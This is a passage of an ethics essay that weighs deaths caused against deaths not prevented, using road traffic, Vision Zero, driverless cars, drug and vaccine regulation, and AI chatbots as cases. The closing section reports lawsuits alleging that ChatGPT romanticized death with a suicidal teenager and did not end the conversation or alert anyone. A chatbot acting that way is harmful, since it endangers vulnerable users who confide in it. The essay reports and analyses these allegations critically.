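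One difference is that the deity demands deaths in exchange for its gift, whereas no driver needs anybody to die. Under the doctrine of double effect, the deity therefore acts worse than the driver, although the students would only be accepting the deity's terms, not killing anyone themselves. Another difference is that cars save some lives, such as by getting patients to hospitals, but Calabresi tells his readers that he will later drop the rule against gifts that save lives.

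A third difference makes cars look worse. The deity demands a fixed number of deaths, which no precaution could reduce. People who accept road deaths in exchange for the benefits of driving also have to show that they could not have had nearly the same benefits with fewer deaths, and they rarely can.

Suppose the deity chooses its thousand victims each year from 40 million young adults. Each has a 1 in 40,000 chance of dying that year, a risk valued at $355 if a statistical life is worth $14.2 million. If the gift is worth $1,000 a year to each of them, none has grounds for complaint before the victims are chosen. Older people receive the gift without the risk, but if the arrangement is permanent, later generations of older people will have faced the same risk when they were young. Anyone who thinks that small shared risks justify road deaths should therefore accept a good enough gift, unless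 the deity's motives make the difference. The students who refused the gift seem to have pictured the thousand victims when they considered the deity's offer, but the odds when they considered cars.

### Drivers, pedestrians and people without cars

The case for cars is strongest when only two drivers are involved, because they exchange similar risks, as Hansson's test requires. The exchange becomes less fair if one of them buys a much heavier vehicle. Vehicle size matters even more to people outside cars. Miner and colleagues cite an American study in which children were eight times as likely to die when hit by an SUV as by a traditional car. SUVs now make up 46% of cars sold worldwide.

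Culver emphasizes that pedestrians pose almost no danger to drivers. About 10% of pedestrians die when a car hits them at 40 km/h, 25% at 50 km/h, 50% at 70 km/h and 90% at 90 km/h, while the driver sits inside a frame designed to absorb the impact. But many pedestrians also drive, and for them the risks they face on foot and impose when driving may balance out over a week or a year.

The risks and benefits of cars do not balance out for children, who are too young to consent or to drive. Road crashes are the leading cause of death for people aged 5 to 29. One could reply that children will get the benefits later, when they drive, so the risk is worth taking over a whole life. An ex ante contractualist can accept this reply, but it doesn't help the parents of a child who dies at seven, and it doesn't apply to children who will never be able to afford a car.

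There are only 16 cars for every 100 people in the world, so most people face the risks of cars without owning one. According to WHO, low-income countries have 1% of the world's motor vehicles, yet their residents are three times as likely to die on the road as people in high-income countries. IHME found a larger gap, with 43.8 deaths per 100,000 people in low-income countries and 7.5 in high-income ones. At the higher rate, a person's yearly risk is about 1 in 2,300. Some of the harm also comes from cars driven in other countries. Miner and colleagues note that workers dismantle old lead batteries mainly in places with few cars.

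A villager who walks along a highway benefits from motor traffic, because trucks bring food and medicine and buses take people to town. She benefits much less from the speed of the private cars that pass her. An aggregationist could still approve of the highway if the drivers' gains were large enough. For Hansson, and for contractualists who consider only risks and gains in advance, it matters whether her own benefits outweigh her own risks.

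People on every side of this question should condemn deaths that somebody could prevent cheaply. Footpaths, safe crossings and lower speeds near villages would reduce the danger without ending motor transport. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimates that better trauma care in low- and middle-income countries could save more than 200,000 lives a year. A driver who fatally hits a villager causes her death, but an agency that built a fast road through her village without a crossing shares responsibility because it could predict such deaths.

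### A target of zero

In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy that puts much of this responsibility on the agencies. Under this policy, no death or serious injury on the roads is ethically acceptable, and because people will always make mistakes, those who design roads and vehicles must ensure that an ordinary mistake does not kill. In practice this means low speeds where cars mix with pedestrians, and barriers between opposing lanes on faster roads.

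WHO now promotes a similar method, the "safe system" approach, and WHO's director-general has said that all road deaths are preventable and "none are acceptable". The approach is part of a UN declaration of July 2026, which 162 countries supported. Only the United States voted against the declaration. Its delegate objected, among other things, to "restrictions on freedom of mobility".

Sweden's road deaths fell from about 540 in 1997 to roughly 210 in 2025. The 2025 figure is calculated from a rate of 20 deaths per million people, the lowest in the EU according to The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths drop slightly in 2025*. The American rate was about 107 per million. But Sweden missed its first target of halving deaths by 2007, and it is hard to say how much of the later improvement came from the policy. Swedish roads were already among the world's safest in 1997, and Denmark's rate is now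 almost as low, at 23 per million. Sweden was also not among the ten countries, including Belarus, Japan and Norway, that cut their road deaths by more than half between 2010 and 2021.

Critics object that a government with a target of zero road deaths would have to keep spending on road safety even when the same money would save more lives elsewhere. The Norwegian road-safety researcher Rune Elvik argued in 1999 that eliminating road deaths could cost so much that overall mortality would rise. This is a serious objection to giving road deaths absolute priority over other deaths, but a weaker one to keeping zero as a long-term goal and taking the most effective measures first.

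Vision Zero also trades lives for mobility more than its principle suggests. Culver observes that a government could end car deaths by banning cars, and Sweden has not done so. The Swedish government accepts some deaths every year when it decides how fast to lower speeds and rebuild roads, but it refuses to set a number of deaths at which it may stop trying to prevent more. If a barrier is too expensive today, at $20 million per life saved, a cost-benefit analyst can reject it and stop there, while a Swedish engineer has to keep looking for a cheaper one.

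### Fewer deaths, different people

Driverless cars could save lives without making anyone travel less. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, analyzed more than 270 million miles driven by its own cars and found that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). There is less evidence on deaths because fatal crashes are rare. At the average American rate, 270 million miles would lead to about three deaths, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of causing none.

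That same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt.

The ban may be reasonable despite the 82%, which is an average over all the driving that Waymo analyzed and does not measure how the cars behave around freeway construction, where traffic is fast and workers stand close to it. The ban also left the cars on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. But passengers who cannot take a driverless car on the freeway may ride with a more dangerous human driver instead. The state loses little by waiting if Waymo can correct the fault quickly, but a ban that lasts years could cause more injuries than it prevents.

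A lower average risk of death may not be enough to justify switching to driverless cars. Suppose a city has a million people, 10,000 of whom are road workers, and the switch would cut yearly deaths by 82% but double the deaths among the workers.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Road workers (10,000) | 5 | 10 |
| Other residents (990,000) | 95 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 18 |

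An aggregationist would switch. A contractualist who compares risks one person at a time would not, because each worker's yearly risk would rise by 5 in 10,000, while each other resident's would fall by less than 1 in 10,000. This makes each worker's complaint more than five times as strong as anyone else's. Yet if the human drivers stayed, 87 other residents would die each year to spare five workers, which is very hard to defend. Francis's version of limited aggregation avoids this result because death is at stake on both sides, so all the claims count.

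A rights theorist could allow the switch but insist that the company reduce the workers' risk or compensate them for it. The best solution may be to let the cars drive everywhere except near roadworks, which would protect the workers and still save most of the others. California took a roughly similar approach when it closed the freeways but not the streets.

Suppose instead that the switch lowers everyone's risk by 82%. Some of the 18 people who die will be people no human driver would have hit, and their families can truthfully say that they would have lived without the new cars. But the switch lowered the risk for each of the 18 too, so none had an ex ante complaint. Even a contractualist who considers only the harms people actually suffer can favor the switch, because the deaths on each side are equally serious and the numbers can break the tie. The company would cause deaths, whereas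 before it only failed to prevent them. Rejecting the switch for that reason would require counting each death the company causes as more than five and a half times as bad as a death it allows. So fewer deaths seem to be enough to justify the switch when nobody's risk goes up, even if different people die.

Culver warns that the promise of driverless cars can become an excuse to leave today's roads as they are. Replacing human drivers will take many years, and pedestrians need crossings in the meantime.

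### What would settle the dispute?

Better data could settle much of the disagreement about cars. The most useful data would compare the lifetime benefits and risks of motor traffic for people who never drive with those of a realistic alternative, such as good buses and slower streets. IHME found that Ghana's road death rate rose by 48.5% between 2010 and 2023. If Ghanaians without cars still gain more from trucks, buses and ambulances than they lose from the danger, aggregationists, ex ante contractualists and Hansson could all accept motor traffic there, once the government has taken the reasonable precautions. If those people lose overall, only the aggregationists could still accept it, and only if drivers gain enough.

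Data of this kind would not persuade a strict ex post contractualist, who holds that a small shared risk does not justify a road death if the survivors gain only convenience. On that view, most driving is wrong even in Sweden, where about 210 people still die on the roads each year after almost three decades of Vision Zero.

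## Is a death caused worse than a death not prevented? Medicines

The benefit of a medicine is often survival, whereas the benefit of driving is mostly convenience. A drug can kill some patients and save others, and if a regulator keeps it off the market, the people it would have saved die. Aggregationists count both kinds of death equally. Anyone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one has to say how much worse, because that determines which drugs people can get.

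### Safe for whom, and for what?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must find a drug safe and effective before a company may sell it. Every drug can do harm, so "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks, according to the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). This judgment of net benefit covers only a stated use, in a stated group of patients, under the conditions on the label.

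FDA reviewers consider how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how much the drug helps, what harm it does and how doctors could limit that harm, but they don't reduce this judgment to a single number. They tolerate more risk when a disease is deadly and nothing else works, and less when safer treatments exist or when the drug is for prevention and many of the people taking it are healthy.

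Because the FDA judges a drug by its effect on the whole group, it may refuse one that some patients want. Suppose 5% of the patients who take a drug die from it, each losing four years of life, and one in ten of the survivors gains an extra year. Among 10,000 patients, 500 die and lose 2,000 years in total, while 950 gain a year each, so the drug fails. If a blood test could pick out the 1,000 patients whom the drug can help, 50 of them would die and lose 200 years in total, the other 950 would gain a year each, and the drug would pass.

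Reviewers sometimes also count harms to people outside the group. For opioid painkillers, they consider addiction and overdoses among anyone who might get hold of the pills.

### Aspirin for people with diabetes

Doctors often express a drug's benefits as the *number needed to treat*, which is how many people must take it for one to benefit, and its harms as the *number needed to harm*, which is how many must take it for one to suffer a given harm. Each is 1 divided by the difference in risk between people who take the drug and people who don't.

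The British ASCEND trial randomly assigned people with diabetes but no known cardiovascular disease to daily aspirin or a placebo. *Managing thrombotic risk in patients with diabetes* gives the results after an average of 7.4 years. Serious vascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, happened to 8.5% of the aspirin group and 9.6% of the placebo group. Major bleeding happened to 4.1% and 3.2%. So

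number needed to treat = 1 / (0.096 − 0.085) ≈ 91,

number needed to harm = 1 / (0.041 − 0.032) ≈ 111.

If 10,000 such people took aspirin, about 110 would avoid a vascular event and 90 would have a major bleed. Whether that is a net benefit depends on how bad the events are, which varies. *Reliability of major bleeding events in UK routine data* reports that the trial counted vascular events ranging from a brief stroke-like episode to death, and bleeds including bleeding in the brain, bleeding that threatened sight, and stomach bleeding that led to a hospital stay or death. Aspirin does more harm than good if the average bleed is more than about 1.2 times as bad as the average vascular event.

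Even with 15,480 participants, the trial's estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 50 to 350 for the number needed to treat, and from about 60 to 350 for the number needed to harm. The balance of benefit and harm also depends on the patients. In a trial of older adults, few of whom had diabetes, aspirin increased major bleeding without reducing cardiovascular disease.

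### When one person has both the risk and the benefit

Aspirin has roughly a 1 in 91 chance of helping a woman who takes it and a 1 in 111 chance of harming her. Her doctor can tell her both numbers before she decides, and she can refuse. Nobody has to weigh her losses against a stranger's gains, so the objection about the separateness of persons does not arise. A contractualist who considers risks in advance can accept the treatment if she can expect to benefit on balance, and a rights theorist can accept it because she agreed.

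The difference between causing and allowing harm also matters less here. If the patient wants to avoid a disabling stroke, she has little reason to care whether it results from taking aspirin or from not taking it. A doctor who weighed strokes caused by aspirin more heavily might advise her to accept a higher total risk, and that advice would do more to protect the doctor's record than to protect her.

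Vaccines for healthy children fit this picture less well. A child cannot consent and is not ill, and some of the benefit goes to other people. Frick's imaginary vaccine, given to children who would otherwise die, avoids that last problem because each child gains. But Shattock, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health*, describe a paradox in real programs. As vaccination reduces the spread of a disease, the direct benefit to each vaccinated child shrinks, because there is less disease left to catch. (Tetanus is an exception, since it does not spread from person to person.)

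In a town where measles has almost disappeared, a vaccinated child therefore bears a small risk partly for the sake of others. But the same child is much better off than in a town where nobody vaccinates. That comparison matters under Hansson's idea of a fair exchange of risks, because the other children's vaccinations also protect this child. The idea is harder to apply to a child with an unusually high risk of a bad reaction, whom doctors should exempt if they can identify the danger.

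### Thalidomide: a harm with almost nothing to set against it

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries prescribed it, including for nausea in pregnancy. Taken early in pregnancy, it caused severe malformations, most famously missing or shortened limbs. It is usually estimated to have affected more than 10,000 babies, many of whom died soon after birth. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in West Germany in November 1961. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better evidence of safety and never approved it. But the American company seeking approval had already given samples to doctors, and 17 affected children were born there.

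Thalidomide fails whether it is judged by net benefit or by harm done. It improved sleep and reduced nausea, but the babies it injured got neither benefit, and other sedatives were available. Kelsey's delay therefore deprived American patients of very little. This makes the case a poor guide to drugs that save lives, because delaying those drugs also harms people.

Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. The requirement didn't quite fit the case, since thalidomide was an effective sedative. The FDA later approved it for a painful complication of leprosy and then for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with strict rules to prevent pregnancy during treatment. The drug's risks, which were indefensible in treating insomnia, were reasonable for people with cancer.

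### Rofecoxib: counting the extra heart attacks

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, had a more substantial benefit. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause ulcers and bleeding in the gut. The VIGOR trial compared rofecoxib with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, both relieved the disease about equally well, but rofecoxib roughly halved serious gut injuries. It also led to more heart attacks. *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* gives the numbers for this trial and for APPROVe, a later trial that compared rofecoxib with a placebo.

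| Trial | Average length | Non-fatal heart attacks, rofecoxib | Non-fatal heart attacks, comparison | Number needed to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR (against naproxen) | 7 months | 18 of 4,047 | 4 of 4,029 | 289 |
| APPROVe (against placebo) | 2.5 years | 19 of 1,287 | 6 of 1,299 | 99 |

VIGOR's investigators suggested that naproxen might have protected the heart, which would have made rofecoxib look worse than it was. That could not explain why rofecoxib also carried a higher cardiovascular risk than placebo in APPROVe.

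To estimate how many people rofecoxib harmed outside trials, researchers need to know how much it raised risk in ordinary use. *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS* summarizes a large study of patients taking painkillers, in which Graham and colleagues compared drug use in 8,143 cases of serious coronary heart disease with drug use among similar people without the disease. The odds of serious disease were 1.59 times as high with rofecoxib as with celecoxib, a related drug. The ratio was 1.47 at rofecoxib doses of up to 25 mg a day and 3.58 at higher doses. If celecoxib was harmless, about 37% (0.59/1.59) of the cases among rofecoxib users would not have happened without the drug.

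The national toll then follows from a simple formula:

extra cases = person-years of use × normal yearly risk × (relative risk − 1).

For example, if a million people took the drug for a year and 1% of them would normally have developed serious heart disease, a relative risk of 1.59 would mean 5,900 extra cases. Graham and colleagues combined estimates of this kind with the number of American prescriptions. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* gives their result as up to 120,000 cardiovascular events, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal.

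The number of deaths is less certain than the number of events. In the study of painkiller users, 27% of the cases were fatal, which would imply about 32,500 deaths among 120,000 events. In VIGOR and APPROVe together, seven people died of coronary heart disease on rofecoxib and seven on the comparison treatments. Those numbers are too small to rule out that the drug caused deaths, but they don't support any particular death toll.

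Even if rofecoxib's toll was large, some patients might have sensibly chosen it, such as someone with a healthy heart who had nearly died of a bleeding ulcer. But patients needed to know the risk to make that choice, and *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that the published results of another Merck trial omitted some participants' deaths. Merck could have disclosed the deaths and still sold the drug to people who would benefit, so the drug's benefits do not excuse the omission.

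The danger was also hard to confirm quickly. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* examines when British records could have revealed it. In the drug's second year on the market, current users had a 48% higher risk than past users, but there were too few cases to rule out chance. In the third year the estimate was 46% and statistically significant. In a case like this one, a regulator who waits for significance allows another year of heart attacks, but acting on every doubtful signal will remove some good drugs.

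### RotaShield: one harm rate, two answers

Almost every child catches rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea. In August 1998 the FDA licensed the first vaccine against it, RotaShield. Intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it, had appeared as a possible side effect in trials. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports five cases among 10,054 infants who received candidate rotavirus vaccines and one among 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference could have been due to chance.

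By July 1999 the CDC had 15 reports of the condition in vaccinated infants and recommended suspending the vaccine. It found that the risk was 20 to 30 times normal in the two weeks after the first dose, and estimated one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants vaccinated. In October an advisory committee withdrew the recommendation to vaccinate, and the manufacturer, Wyeth, took the vaccine off the market. This ended the vaccine's use worldwide, according to *A benefit–risk analysis of rotavirus vaccination, France, 2015*.

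VAX Report's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus* reports that rotavirus was then killing about 20 people a year in the United States and 600,000 worldwide. In developing countries, about 1 in 200 infected children died. The United States had roughly 4 million births a year, so a child in a poor country was about a thousand times as likely to die from rotavirus as an American child.

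The table below shows how this difference affects the result. For the United States, it assumes that the vaccine prevents 80% of deaths and that 1% of the extra bowel obstructions are fatal despite treatment. The 80% is the vaccine's protection against severe illness, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*. For poor countries, the table makes the much harsher assumptions that the vaccine prevents only half the deaths and that every extra obstruction is fatal.

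| Per 10,000 infants | United States | Poor countries |
|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths without the vaccine | 0.05 | 50 |
| Extra bowel obstructions | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Deaths prevented | 0.04 | 25 |
| Deaths caused | 0.01–0.02 | 1–2 |
| Deaths prevented per death caused | 2–4 | 12.5–25 |

On these assumptions, the vaccine saves more lives than it takes in both places. But someone who thinks a death caused is five times as bad as a death not prevented should reject it in the United States and use it in poor countries. The same person can reach both conclusions without applying a double standard or valuing poor children's lives less. Even on the harshest assumptions, they would have to consider a death caused more than 12 times as bad to reject the vaccine in poor countries too.

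The American decision also took account of harms other than death. Rotavirus put tens of thousands of American children in the hospital each year, which counted in the vaccine's favor. The CDC also cites a consideration against the vaccine, the perception that giving fluids by mouth could prevent most of the severe complications. So the committee was partly comparing the vaccine with better use of an existing treatment, which was a reasonable baseline for a country with good access to care.

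Few children in poor countries had that alternative. The bioethicist Charles Weijer argued that it was "imperialistic" to apply the American standard where 1 in 200 children died of rotavirus. He calculated that even in the worst case RotaShield would cause 2,000 to 3,000 deaths a year. Umesh Parashar of the CDC pointed out that nobody had tested the vaccine in Africa or Asia, where other oral vaccines had worked less well. This justified a trial there but was a weak reason to abandon the vaccine. If 50 of every 10,000 children would die of rotavirus, a vaccine that caused two fatal obstructions in the same number would break even by preventing 4% of those deaths. The side effect might have been more common in Africa or Asia, but not plausibly common enough to reverse the result.

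Walker, Akramuzzaman and Lanata replied to Weijer in *Future of research into rotavirus vaccine* that cost-effectiveness was also central to whether poor countries should adopt such a vaccine. Even if the vaccine was well worth its risks, a health ministry could save more children by spending the money on something else.

### What the delay cost

Two safer vaccines, Rotarix and RotaTeq, were each tested in trials of more than 60,000 infants and were widely licensed around 2006. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* calls the American withdrawal prudent but argues that the failure to test and use RotaShield in developing countries "may have cost millions of lives".

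That is probably too high. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination* (Clark, Tate and colleagues, 2019) estimated that a standard schedule of the newer vaccines would reduce rotavirus deaths in 135 low- and middle-income countries by 38%. If every country had introduced RotaShield at once, and it had done as well against 600,000 deaths a year, it would have saved about 1.4 million children in six years. Vaccination programs take years to expand, so a figure in the hundreds of thousands is more plausible. That is still far more than any estimate of the deaths the vaccine would have caused.

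The newer vaccines also cause intussusception, though less often. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* reports one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants in several richer countries, and no significant increase in seven African countries. For children born in a single year, Clark and colleagues estimated that the standard schedule would prevent about 74,000 deaths and cause 201, or one for every 369 prevented. With pessimistic assumptions about access to hospitals, they estimated one for every 168.

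Health authorities have openly accepted this trade. Manufacturers had set age limits for the vaccines to reduce the risk of intussusception, but in poor countries the limits excluded many children who came late to the clinic. An earlier analysis estimated that lifting the limits would prevent 154 deaths for each one it caused, and the World Health Organization recommended lifting them. Clark and colleagues also found that giving the first dose soon after birth might prevent more deaths and cause fewer. If further trials confirm this, health authorities should replace the current schedule, even though it has been successful.

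### Two ways for a regulator to be wrong

Countries that approved thalidomide or kept rofecoxib on the market too long exposed patients to a harmful drug. Countries where rotavirus was killing children made the opposite error when they went without RotaShield, a useful vaccine.

| | Approving a harmful drug | Delaying a good drug |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | People who take it, and sometimes their children | People whose disease goes untreated |
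| What others can see | Injuries after a particular treatment | Deaths from a familiar disease |
| Whom people blame | The company and the regulator | Usually nobody |
| How it ends | Warnings or withdrawal | Approval |

The factors in the middle rows give officials an incentive to fear wrongful approval more than wrongful rejection, whatever they believe about ethics. The best quantitative evidence on whether approval standards reflect this bias concerns the statistical threshold for proving that a drug works. Trials conventionally allow a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing and are large enough to give a drug that works about an 80% chance. If half of 1,000 drugs work, about 12 useless ones would pass and 100 good ones would fail.

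If half the drugs tested work, making the test slightly stricter than this convention, without changing the size of the trial, would reject about 4.8 more good drugs for every additional useless one. The convention therefore makes sense only if approving a useless drug is about 4.8 times as bad as rejecting a good one.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, looked for the trial size and threshold that would minimize the total expected harm to patients with each disease, including those in the trial. They used American data on the burden of each disease to estimate the harm of rejecting a drug that works, and weighed it against the side effects of approving one that doesn't. The final version of the study, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives an optimal threshold of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic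 cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The 2015 version gave 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

So the usual threshold is far too strict for some deadly diseases and slightly too lenient for a milder one. This is good evidence against using one threshold for every disease, but weaker evidence about how officials decide. The FDA says it may accept more uncertainty about drugs for serious diseases with few treatments, and reviewers consider much more than one threshold. An article from FEE, a free-market foundation, argues that the study understates the harm done by caution, because expensive trials discourage companies from developing new drugs. That is probably right, though cheaper trials would also let companies bring forward more drugs that don't work.

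The calculation gives a death from side effects the same weight as a death from untreated disease, so it cannot settle whether one is worse than the other. People who think deaths from side effects are worse can accept every figure in the study and still prefer a stricter threshold.

### Reasons to fear approval more

Public trust is one reason to give extra weight to the harms a medicine causes. Parents who hear that officials kept a dangerous vaccine in use may refuse other vaccines. According to the Shattock study, measles vaccination alone saved 93.7 million lives over 50 years, or about 1.9 million a year. If a scare over RotaShield had reduced that protection by 1% worldwide, about 19,000 more people would have died each year. In the United States, where RotaShield might have saved 16 lives a year, a very small loss of trust could have outweighed the benefit.

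On the earlier assumptions, the vaccine could have saved about 228,000 children a year in poor countries. To cancel out that benefit, the scare would have had to reduce protection against measles there by about 12%. That seems unlikely, though small falls in vaccination can lead to large outbreaks. The risk of losing trust is therefore a good reason for caution in some places, but it is one more consequence to estimate and does not show that causing a death is worse in itself. Officials can also lose trust by withdrawing useful vaccines or by changing their advice without good evidence.

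Defenders of caution also argue that requiring trials before approval produces better evidence. Before approval, a company has a strong reason to run good trials. Afterwards, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, so a mistaken approval can last for years. This supports demanding evidence early rather than simply trusting hopeful patients. But people who die while waiting cannot benefit from the better evidence. When a disease is killing many people, the same argument supports paying for a quick trial, which nobody completed for RotaShield in the countries that needed it most.

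The last defense is that an official who approves a fatal drug is responsible for helping to cause the deaths, while an official who delays a good one only lets the disease continue. But a regulator that forbids a willing company to sell a drug to a willing patient is closer to someone who stops a rescuer than to someone who doesn't attempt a rescue. The defense fits an aid agency that chooses not to buy a vaccine much better than it fits a government that bans one.

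It is also unclear whom the extra weight would protect. A newborn in a country with high rotavirus mortality faced about a 50 in 10,000 chance of dying of the disease and at most a 2 in 10,000 chance of dying because of RotaShield. By withholding the vaccine to avoid harming that child, the official would leave the same child at much greater risk.

### What vaccination owes the people it injures

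Shattock and colleagues estimate that vaccination against 14 diseases has prevented 154 million deaths since 1974, 146 million of them among children under five. They combined 22 models covering 194 countries to compare the actual record with a scenario without vaccination from 1974 on. Measles vaccination accounts for 61% of the total. The estimate leaves out smallpox eradication and vaccines against influenza and COVID-19, so the full benefit is larger. But much of the total comes from extending models to places and years without direct estimates, and the study gives no reliable margin of error.

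The study does not count deaths caused by vaccines, so a benefit-harm ratio cannot be calculated from it. No plausible number of such deaths would come close to 154 million. But that total does not comfort parents whose child was killed by a vaccine, and many governments accept that they owe such families something.

In the United States, a 1986 law created a program that pays people injured by vaccines without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, funds the awards. Three doses of a rotavirus vaccine raise $2.25 per child, or $225,000 per 100,000 children. With one to six extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 children, that is $37,500 to $225,000 per case. Unlike the farmer Jeb with his 50 cents, an injured child can receive far more than an equal share of the fund.

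The payments do not make up for a death. The 1986 law set the award for a death at $250,000, far below the value of a statistical life. It also protected manufacturers from most lawsuits, partly to keep them in the market, so compensating victims was not its only purpose. Still, the law separates the question of whether to vaccinate from the question of what is owed to those harmed, which a net total of lives does not. A government can decide to vaccinate because many more children will live, and still treat the few it harms as having a special claim.

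No similar fund pays the families of children who die because a good vaccine arrived late. An aggregationist may find this arbitrary, since those children died too. Someone who distinguishes causing harm from allowing it can defend the difference in treatment without opposing the vaccine. On this view, the distinction affects what a government owes people afterwards more than whether it should go ahead with the vaccine.

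### Trials, trust and what parents would choose

Better evidence could resolve much of the dispute. For a medicine like RotaShield, regulators would need to know how well it works and how often it kills in the places that might use it, how soon a safer version could replace it, and how many people refuse other vaccines after officials keep or withdraw one with a known danger. The argument from trust depends on that effect on other vaccines, which is probably the least studied of these questions.

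This kind of evidence matters to American policy again because the US health department stopped recommending the rotavirus vaccine for every baby in January 2026. A judge has put the change on hold, as Shalev (2026) reports in *Kennedy Cut Six Vaccines; Six Diseases May Follow Measles*. In August, the White House sought further changes to the childhood vaccine schedule through an executive order. KFF expects the order to have little immediate effect, partly because states increasingly set their own policies (*The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*, 2026). If vaccination rates begin to differ between states, researchers may be able to compare the illness that follows lower vaccination with the bowel obstructions avoided.

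When the same children face both risks, one could also ask their parents. If parents who understood the figures would choose the vaccine, an official who refused it to avoid causing deaths would need a reason that did not depend on the children's interests. Parents' choices would do less to settle the question if the vaccine mainly protected other people's children, because people could agree on all the figures and still disagree about how many lives must be saved to justify causing one death.

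## AI systems in use: harms counted, benefits estimated

In October 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told Politico's podcast *Decoded* that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world must accept AI’s ‘bad things’*, reports that Altman thought preventing every hack and scam would require severely restricting access to the technology. He expected people to do "orders of magnitude" more good with it than bad. He would accept "risks that we understand", but not "really catastrophic" ones.

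Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida replied that he "didn't think he [Altman] got elected to make that decision for us", according to International Business Times' *DeSantis Criticizes OpenAI's Altman Over Comments Accepting 'Some Bad Things' From AI* (2026). This objection would stand even if Altman were right about how much good and bad to expect. But elected officials had not made the decision either. DeSantis had failed to get an AI "bill of rights" through Florida's legislature, where House leaders wanted to leave the issue to the federal government. Congress had not yet passed a law on AI. Florida's attorney general has since turned to the courts, and WFSU News' *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026) describes a filing in the lawsuit the state began in June.

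Altman's comparison is also less informative than it sounds, because good uses can outnumber harmful ones without outweighing them. Suppose people use a chatbot helpfully 1,000 times for every harmful use. If a helpful use is worth $1 on average and a harmful one costs $5,000, the harm is five times the benefit. Altman may have meant value rather than numbers, but then he needs to estimate the value of both the benefits and the harms. Drug companies have to provide such evidence for every approved use before they sell anything, but chatbot makers do not.

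### Suicide and the number of users

Suicide is a good test of what anyone knows, because people on several sides have offered figures. In September 2025 Altman told the interviewer Tucker Carlson that about 15,000 people in the world kill themselves each week. If 10% of them use ChatGPT, then

0.10 × 15,000 = 1,500

people a week may have talked to it and then died. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said. Fortune (2025) cites the World Health Organization's figure of about 720,000 suicides a year, or 13,800 a week, which would make the result about 1,400.

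Altman arrived at 1,500 by assuming that ChatGPT's users, a tenth of humanity, die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else. The same calculation would produce the same figure for any other group of that size, so it doesn't show whether talking to ChatGPT saves lives, causes deaths or makes no difference.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that in a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of some 800 million weekly users. Most of them will not die by suicide, and some users who do never mention it to a chatbot. The figure shows how often the company has an opportunity to help or to do harm, but not what happens afterwards.

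In January 2026 Elon Musk, who owns the rival chatbot Grok, told people not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT. He was responding to a post on X that linked it to nine deaths. Altman objected to this bare count of harms, answering that almost a billion people used ChatGPT and that some of them might be in a fragile mental state. But he then used the same kind of count against Musk's company Tesla, saying that more than 50 people had apparently died in crashes related to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system.

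Nine deaths among a billion users are not enough to calculate ChatGPT's harm rate. The count includes only deaths that somebody had noticed and made public, and the chatbot may not have caused all nine. The rate would be remarkably low if those were all the deaths it had caused.

### What the lawsuits can establish

The courts now have many more cases. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that one San Francisco judge was handling 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI by December 1, 2026. The family, whose 15-year-old son died in April, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical discussions, romanticized death, and did not end the conversation or alert anyone when he asked whether he should kill himself. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers another suit, in which a mother blames the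 chatbot's design for her daughter's death.

The number of suits is a poor guide to the number of deaths. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three new cases in October, of which one concerned a death and two concerned damage to mental health. Counting suits may miss many deaths, because some families never see the conversations or never find a lawyer. It may also include people who would have died without the chatbot.

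In a trial over one death, lawyers can obtain the conversation with ChatGPT, ask what the company knew and compare the design with a safer one. This evidence could show that ChatGPT contributed to the death, but not how many other users it helped.

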